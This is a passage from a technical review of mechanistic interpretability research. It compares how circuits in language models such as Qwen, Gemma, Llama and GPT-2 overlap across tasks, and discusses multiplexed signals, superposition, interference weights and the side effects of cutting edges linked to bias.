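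They designed the tasks to separate the ability a task requires from the words in its prompts. For example, "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" require the same calculation but are written differently. Spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" in words involves the same expression as the first prompt but requires no calculation.

The circuits for different tasks generally had little structural overlap. Overlap was relatively high between calculation in digits and calculation in words, and between spelling out an expression and converting it back. It was not as high between calculating an expression and spelling it out, although both tasks start from the same expression. The circuits therefore seem to depend more on what the model has to do than on the symbols it reads.

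The functional results are more complicated. The table gives the faithfulness of six circuits in Qwen3-8B, each tested on six tasks. Bold marks a circuit tested on its own task.

| Circuit from | Calculation, digits | Calculation, words | Spelling out | Verb agreement | Pronoun gender | Naming a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation, digits | **0.60** | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
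| Calculation, words | 0.61 | **0.57** | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | **0.98** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | **1.13** | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Pronoun gender | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 | **1.01** | 0.53 |
| Naming a category | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 | **0.94** |

The two calculation circuits are interchangeable, and both are almost useless for the three language tasks. This is the strongest evidence for Kisako and colleagues' conclusion that arithmetic and language tasks rely on largely separate circuits.

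The separation is much weaker in the other direction. The three language circuits recover 0.23–0.29 of the signal for calculation in digits, which is 38–48% of what calculation's own circuit recovers (0.60). This share is 23–59% in the other Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B. It is consistently low only in Gemma-2-2B, at 5–22%.

The language tasks don't form one clear group either. The circuit for naming a category recovers only 0.07 of the signal for verb agreement and 0.08 for pronoun gender, less than it recovers for arithmetic. This fits poorly with a language module, but it is compatible with each task having a partly separate circuit.

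Kisako and colleagues don't report how much a random 2.5% of edges recovers on each task, so the score of 0.24 on calculation could come from shared circuitry or from a task whose score is easy to raise. They calculate a faithfulness ratio for each prompt and then average the ratios, and they warn that small differences between the clean and corrupted scores can inflate the results.

They also tested whether the model uses the same edges to parse sentences and arithmetic. In one task, the model must identify which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. In the other, it must identify the main word of the innermost phrase in a sentence such as "many students study". Both tasks require grouping words or symbols into a hierarchy. In Qwen3-8B, the sentence-parsing circuit recovered 0.18 on the arithmetic task, compared with 0.57 for the arithmetic-parsing circuit. The arithmetic-parsing circuit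 recovered 0.14 on the sentence task, compared with 0.69 for the sentence-parsing circuit.

The verb agreement circuit scored 0.31 on arithmetic parsing, higher than the sentence parsing circuit, although verb agreement has no obvious connection to the order of operations. This may be partly because the test scored only the first token of the answer. When Kisako and colleagues scored the whole answer, the agreement, pronoun and category circuits did worse on this task, so scoring only one token can apparently make two circuits look more interchangeable than they are.

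### Judging, with and without a scale

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) report much more sharing in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had the model give ratings from 1 to 5 on five tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one statement follows from another, how similar two sentences are, how good a model's response is, and how positive a review is. They scored edges with a version of edge attribution patching that also follows information between token positions, then compared the 200 highest-scoring edges for each task.

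In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits of any two tasks shared about half or more of their components, but fewer of their edges. In Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B, the circuits overlapped less in their edges but still used largely the same components. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the rating signal. That is a tiny part of the graph, since tracing just the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B involved about 1.46 million candidate edges.

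Feldhus and colleagues measured the split-half ceiling by comparing circuits found from two halves of the same task's data. In Gemma-3-12B, the Jaccard index was 0.22 for the review data and 0.26 for judging responses, compared with 0.005–0.068 for random edges. They report that the split-half overlap in this model met or exceeded the overlap between tasks, and was comparable or higher in the other models they tested. An edge overlap of 0.2 between two tasks would therefore be close to the most one could expect here, even though the index runs from 0 to 1.

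The rating format could account for some of this sharing, because all five tasks have the same five possible answers. To separate judgement from format, Feldhus and colleagues also asked for verdicts such as "Yes" or "No" on the same texts. Of the 17 heads they analysed for grammar in Gemma-3-12B, three belonged to both the rating and yes-or-no circuits, nine only to the rating circuit, and five only to the yes-or-no circuit. This is an overlap of only 0.18 between two formats of the same task.

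They call the part that both formats share the latent evaluator. To test its function, they saved its activations from a prompt that called for the top rating and inserted them into a prompt that called for a negative verdict. When the task was to judge whether one statement follows from another, this changed the verdict to positive in 99.1% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, but in at most 4.2% in the other four models. For sentence similarity, the rate was 100% in Qwen2.5-7B, 96.8% in Gemma-3-27B and 5.1% in Qwen2.5-14B.

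When a transfer fails, Feldhus and colleagues think the judgement is usually intact but the later, format-specific heads don't use it. They acknowledge that the shared components could instead carry different signals in the two formats. Their experiments with single directions favour the first explanation, but the transfer test clearly supports a common judgement only in some combinations of model and task.

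They also tested specificity by setting the shared components to zero and asking the model factual questions. The results depend on what one compares them with:

| Model | Accuracy on clinical questions | Without the shared components | Without random components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 47% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88% | 85% | 63% |
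| Gemma-3-27B | 79% | 82% | 80% |

In four of the models, removing the shared components lowers accuracy on factual questions no more than removing random components does. Feldhus and colleagues take this as evidence that the shared components are specialised for judging. That seems right for Qwen2.5-14B, though its results with random components removed varied widely. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy still falls by about 30 points, so the shared components also matter a good deal for factual questions, though less than other components of the same type. In Gemma-3-12B, removing them does much more damage than removing random ones, so that model clearly uses them for more than judging.

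### One task with rare and common words

Circuits for the same task can differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the circuits for copying rare and common words had different edges, but each could largely perform the other's task. A smaller test on subject–verb agreement, which grouped words into four bands by their frequency in the training data, gave the same result in all five Pythia models. The edges shared by most bands recovered nearly all of the circuit's accuracy.

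The study searched for circuits three times within each band of the copying task, which serves a similar purpose to splitting the data in half. These repeated searches also produced different circuits that did the same work, so a difference in edges between rare and common words doesn't by itself show that the model processes them differently. The functional test could reliably detect a circuit's advantage on its own band only if that advantage was at least 0.013–0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model, so it could have missed a smaller difference.

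Sentence templates may matter more than word frequency. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that Franco and colleagues found recurring families among the IOI circuits for individual prompts. This suggests that some of the variation between circuits comes from systematic differences between templates. A circuit found from a mixture of templates could then contain edges that no single sentence uses together.

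### Why the results disagree

The table lists the main structural figures, along with the overlap expected for random circuits where it is known or can be estimated.

| What is compared | Unit | Search | Jaccard index | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks | heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | about 0.05 |
| Six tasks | heads and MLP blocks | RelP | about 0.38 | under 0.05 |
| Six tasks, except the two science sets with each other | neurons | EAP-IG and RelP | at most 0.19 | under 0.02 |
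| One task, two searches | heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG and RelP | 0.23 | under 0.05 |
| One judging task, two halves of the data | edges | position-aware attribution | 0.22–0.26 | 0.005–0.068 |

The measured overlap depends most on the unit being compared. For the same models and tasks, the overlap is 0.56 for components and close to zero for neurons, because two tasks that use different neurons in one MLP block still share the block. The overlap for edges falls somewhere in between, because an edge into an MLP block is more specific than the block itself but can still carry different signals for different tasks.

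How specific a circuit is to its task also depends on its size. In most of the models Li and Subramani studied, the addition circuit became specific when it included the top 1% of components instead of the top 10%. Neuron circuits became less specific as they grew, and the difference between a task's own circuit and others fell from 29.4 points at 10% to 18.1 points at 30%. Kisako and colleagues found something similar with edges. In one test, they gave each task the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of its signal, instead of a fixed 2.5% of edges. The spelling circuits then did worse on calculation, which suggests that the fixed-size ones had included edges that spelling didn't need.

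Removing a circuit can make it look shared between tasks, while keeping only that circuit can make it look task-specific. This can happen when two tasks share some components but each also needs components of its own. Removing either task's circuit removes the shared components, so both tasks fail. Keeping only one task's circuit leaves out components the other task needs, so the other task fails. The heavy damage across tasks that Li and Subramani found is therefore compatible with the poor transfer from arithmetic to language that Kisako and colleagues found.

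Li and Subramani looked for such branches by removing the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. Removing the components exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, as one would expect of a branch. For each of the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components reduced accuracy on other tasks at least as much as on the task itself. If those five tasks have branches of their own, they probably lie in particular neurons or edges, not in whole heads and MLP blocks.

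## What a shared connection carries

An edge that belongs to the circuits of several tasks doesn't necessarily do the same thing in each of them. There are three possible explanations for the sharing:

- General function: the edge does one job that all the tasks need, such as passing on what kind of item a question asks for.
- Multiplexing: the edge carries separate signals for separate tasks, for example in different directions of the same vector, and later nodes pick out the ones they need.
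- Coarse unit: the node at one end of the edge has many smaller parts, and different tasks use different parts, but the graph counts them all as one edge.

Each explanation predicts different results for three experiments.

| Explanation | Move the edge's value from one task's prompt to another's | Delete one direction from the edge | Split the node into smaller units |
|---|---|---|---|
| General function | The second task still runs, but on the content from the first prompt | All the tasks suffer | The same small units recur in every task |
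| Multiplexing | The second task loses its own signal and gets one that it doesn't use | One task suffers and the others mostly don't | The tasks separate only if the units follow the signals' directions |
| Coarse unit | Same as for multiplexing | Depends on whether the small units write in similar directions | Each task has its own units |

An edge can multiplex two tasks' signals and also be too coarse a unit to distinguish them. For example, if two tasks use different neurons in an MLP block, and those neurons write in different directions, the edge leaving the block carries two separable signals. If each signal is instead spread over all the neurons, splitting the block's output into directions will separate the tasks, but splitting the block into neurons won't.

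### Deleting one of two signals

Suppose an edge carries two signals, with strengths $a$ and $b$, along directions $u$ and $v$ of length one:

$$z = a\,u + b\,v .$$

Cutting the edge removes both. Deleting only the direction $u$ removes all of the first signal, along with whatever part of the second lies along $u$. If $\theta$ is the angle between the directions, what remains is

$$b\,(v - \cos\theta\, u), \quad \text{with squared length } b^2(1 - \cos^2\theta).$$

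The second signal therefore loses a fraction $\cos^2\theta$ of its power, which is 1% if the cosine is 0.1 and 25% if it is 0.5. For random directions in GPT-2 small, the loss averages about 0.1%.

The loss of power doesn't always impair the second task. A reader that takes its input along $v$ receives a weaker signal, but one that takes it along the part of $v$ perpendicular to $u$ receives the same signal as before. Determining the effect on the second task therefore requires measuring performance on that task.

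### Moving a signal between tasks

The best evidence for a general function comes from experiments with lists. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a list of objects followed by a question, such as which one is a fruit. They saved the query vectors of certain attention heads at the end of this prompt and inserted them while the model processed a different list and question, such as which object is a vehicle. In 86% of cases, the model then ranked the fruit in the new list above all other items. Moving the query vectors of the same number of random heads never had this effect.

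The queries seem to carry the criterion rather than the answer, because they still worked 80% of the time when the first list contained no fruit. The same heads worked for finding a person by profession (84%) and, less reliably, by nationality (50%), but not for finding a word that rhymes (4%). So their function is fairly general but limited to criteria that depend on meaning.

Tasks that shared heads did not always have interchangeable signals. Heads found on one selection task mostly worked on the others, including choosing the first or last matching item. However, moving the criterion between these first-or-last tasks and other tasks worked poorly. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the queries in the first-or-last tasks mix the criterion with information about the task.

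When the question came before the list, moving the queries had almost no effect, because the model could mark each item as matching or not while reading it. When the researchers marked the wrong item as matching, the model chose that item.

These experiments replace a head's whole query, which combines the signals from all the edges that feed it. They show that the query input carries a general signal, but not which edges supply it.

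*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) also points towards general functions. It searched separately, for each type of relation, for the heads behind a model's tendency to reuse material from its prompt. The searches returned different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly shared a component that worked across types. By contrast, *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings* (2025) found strong task specificity when it kept the inserted signal fixed and changed only which heads received it. The two results are compatible if a few heads are general and most others are not.

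### When the signal does not transfer

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) found many heads that seemed to carry a particular computation but failed this kind of test. The study used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and simple questions about arithmetic, dates, times, digits and comparisons.

In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.88 nats on questions about adding and subtracting times, and by at most 0.49 nats on other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head's output while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. A natural interpretation is that this head passes later nodes information about whether to add or subtract.

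To test this, Quirke moved the head's output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21 nats, but it rose more, by 1.34 nats, when the output came from a prompt that required the same computation as the receiving prompt. The head was therefore carrying broad context from the other prompt rather than the choice of operation. Quirke's main comparison included eight heads or sets of heads whose outputs repaired the damage, and none of them passed the transfer test.

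These failures are evidence against a general, portable signal in those heads, but they don't prove multiplexing. The receiving prompt states its own task, which could override the transferred signal. Quirke checked the method with a direction already known to carry a task. Adding it raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for a different task. The full transfer test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type.

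### The same signal with a different effect

An edge can carry the same value in two tasks and still affect them differently, because the receiving component's response also depends on its other inputs. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested this with prompts that state which of the one-way links A to B, B to C, and A to C exist. They kept the facts the same and asked either whether both links on the path from A through B to C exist or whether the direct link from A to C exists.

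One experiment shifted an early head's output a fixed distance in each direction along a line and measured the effect on later heads. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the question from the path to the direct link more than doubled the early head's effect on one later head, while its effect on another fell almost to zero and changed sign. These effects include every route between the heads, so they can't be attributed to the direct edge alone.

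In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, Mohapatra and Bassett also changed the task without changing the prompt. They averaged the early activations on prompts that ask about fact 2, subtracted the average for prompts that ask about fact 1, and added the difference to the activations on a prompt that asks about fact 1. They also made the reverse edit. Across both directions, the answer switched on all 512 prompts where the two facts call for different answers and stayed correct on all 512 where they call for the same answer. Random changes of this kind never altered the answer.

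Two later heads also switched facts, with the share of their response that came from changes to fact 2 rising by 69 to 97 percentage points. This fits a general function, in which a head responds to whichever fact the answer depends on. But restoring either head's original output undid less than 2% of the change in the answer, so neither head carried much of the task signal by itself.

A further experiment used versions of the two models with extra training on these tasks. The task was to determine whether two links both exist, so one link affects the answer only if the other is present. The same perturbation to an earlier head produced a larger squared response in a later head when the link mattered than when it did not, by 40% in Gemma and 53% in Qwen. A description of an edge's function therefore has to include the context in which the later head receives the signal.

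### Tests of directions and smaller units

The clearest case of multiplexing comes from a small model with too few heads to separate its tasks. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) trained attention models on several regression tasks at once. With four heads and two tasks, each task could have its own pair. With three heads, all three contributed to both tasks, and one had a negative role in one task and a positive role in the other. The model still performed nearly as well as it would have with separate heads.

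Sharing can also reduce accuracy. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026), transformers with three heads, trained on arithmetic, handled separate steps in separate heads. With fewer heads, several steps shared a head and accuracy was low. Both results suggest that a shortage of heads leads to multiplexing, but neither shows how common multiplexing is in a language model with hundreds of heads.

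In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) looked for multiplexing in GPT-2 small by splitting each head and MLP block into directions, as Merullo and colleagues had done for pairs of heads. They learned a mask over these directions for each of three tasks. For IOI, the mask kept about 9% of the directions, and the masked model's prediction matched the original model's in 77% of cases. For the task of choosing a later year, the mask kept about 5%, but only 33% of predictions matched.

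Ahmad, Joshi and Modi then examined head 9.6, one of the IOI circuit's name movers. One direction separates names from words for actions, another responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention, and a third responds almost only to the first token of the text. They conclude that the head multiplexes several independent computations.

This is good evidence that the head handles more than one kind of information, but weaker evidence of multiplexing between tasks. Two of the directions respond to names and could be parts of the same computation. The first-token direction seems to serve a more general function, since a similar one appears in other heads regardless of the task. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi acknowledge that they haven't fully established what each direction causes. A stronger test would delete one direction and check whether the model fails at IOI but can still do a second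 task that uses the same head.

Splitting the node gives more support to the coarse-unit explanation, at least for MLP blocks. The tasks that Li and Subramani compared shared many heads and blocks but few neurons. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found that almost all the edges common to every task's circuit connect one MLP block to another, at all depths. These are the coarsest edges in the graph. In GPT-2 small, each one combines all the possible interactions between 3,072 neurons in one block and 3,072 in another, about 9.4 million pairs, so we should expect different tasks to share them.

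A few shared nodes seem to have general roles. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani examined the three attention heads that appeared in the circuits for all six of their tasks. One is an attention sink, which gives 7.9 times as much attention to the start marker as to the rest of the prompt. The other two attend to the words that matter for each task.

### Superposition and interference

A stream of 768 numbers has room for only 768 directions that are all perpendicular to each other, but it can hold far more if they are allowed to overlap slightly. Researchers use the term superposition when a model represents more features than it has dimensions in this way. A feature is a property of the text, such as "this is a name".

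The overlaps add noise, because a component that reads one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature. If the directions are random and all the features are equally strong, ten other active features add a typical error of $\sqrt{10/768}$, or 11% of the signal, and a hundred add 36%. Superposition therefore works best when only a few features are active at a time.

The same overlaps affect the weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) defines a virtual weight as the direct effect of one feature on another through the residual stream. Like the coupling between two nodes, it depends on how well the two features' directions line up. With too few dimensions, some virtual weights will be large even though they don't help the model. The paper uses the term "interference weights" for virtual weights that are irrelevant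 or harmful to the model's behaviour.

To find some, they trained a language model with one layer, a stream of 256 numbers and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP block with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret than neurons, plus a term for the remaining error. They then wrote out the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in all. For each weight, they defined two quantities:

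- Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse.
- Helpfulness is how much the average loss rises when they remove the weight. It is negative for a harmful weight.

They estimate effectiveness as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\right],$$

where $a$ lists what the weight adds to each token's logit, $p$ is the model's output distribution, and the average is over text. This approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. For example, a weight that adds 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.5 scores 0.125 nats. One that adds 3 to a token with probability 0.0001 scores only 0.00045 nats, although it is three times as large.

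In one example, the model has to predict the final "E" of "ACETYLCHOLINE". The preceding token is "IN", and the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output favours "utions". In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only make the predictions worse. Other contributions offset it by pushing "utions" down. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", which favour plausible endings in capital letters.

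A weight's size was generally an unreliable guide to whether it was helpful or harmful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful, but across the model both kinds came in all sizes. Effectiveness was a better guide. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, and within each type of connection the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed.

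Turner and colleagues found that removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The remaining model was still large. They estimate that 2.4% of the virtual weights, about 8 million out of 331 million, provide 90% of the total helpfulness, counting only helpful weights and measuring each one separately. That is almost three times the number of parameters in the original model. They think a different choice of features might give a sparser description.

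Because of interference, a signal used for one task can slightly disturb another task's answer, and a sensitive enough search could then include the edge that carries it in both circuits. If larger models resemble this one, such accidentally shared edges should be more common among a circuit's weaker edges than among its strongest.

### Cutting a shared edge

A shared edge can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. For five of Li and Subramani's six tasks, removing the components that the task's circuit shared with another did more damage than removing the ones exclusive to it.

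Importance on one task doesn't show what a component does, either. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single head accounts for most of the damage Quirke could do to arithmetic by removing a few heads, but restoring its output while the model processed the problem repaired only 2% of that damage. The head matters mainly while the model produces its answer, and removing it also damaged outputs unrelated to arithmetic. Quirke therefore describes it as supporting the answer instead of calculating it.

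Removing an edge to change one behaviour may damage others. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, used edge attribution patching to find edges behind demographic and gender bias in two GPT-2 models and Llama-2. For prompts such as "Afghan people are so", they replaced the values on these edges with values from a prompt that named no real nationality, or named one towards which the models had shown no bias. This reduced the bias, but it also affected how well the models recognised names of people and places and judged whether sentences were grammatical.

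Chandna and colleagues attribute the side effects to components that bias shares with these other tasks. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the side effects alone how the components are shared. If the edges are multiplexed, deleting only the directions that carry the bias could spare most of the other tasks. But if the edges have a general function, such as passing on which group a word refers to, even that deletion would damage the other tasks.

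The edges behind the bias also changed with the wording of the sentence and after further training, including on unrelated text. Cutting a fixed list of edges could therefore leave some of the bias in place while still harming the tasks that share those edges.
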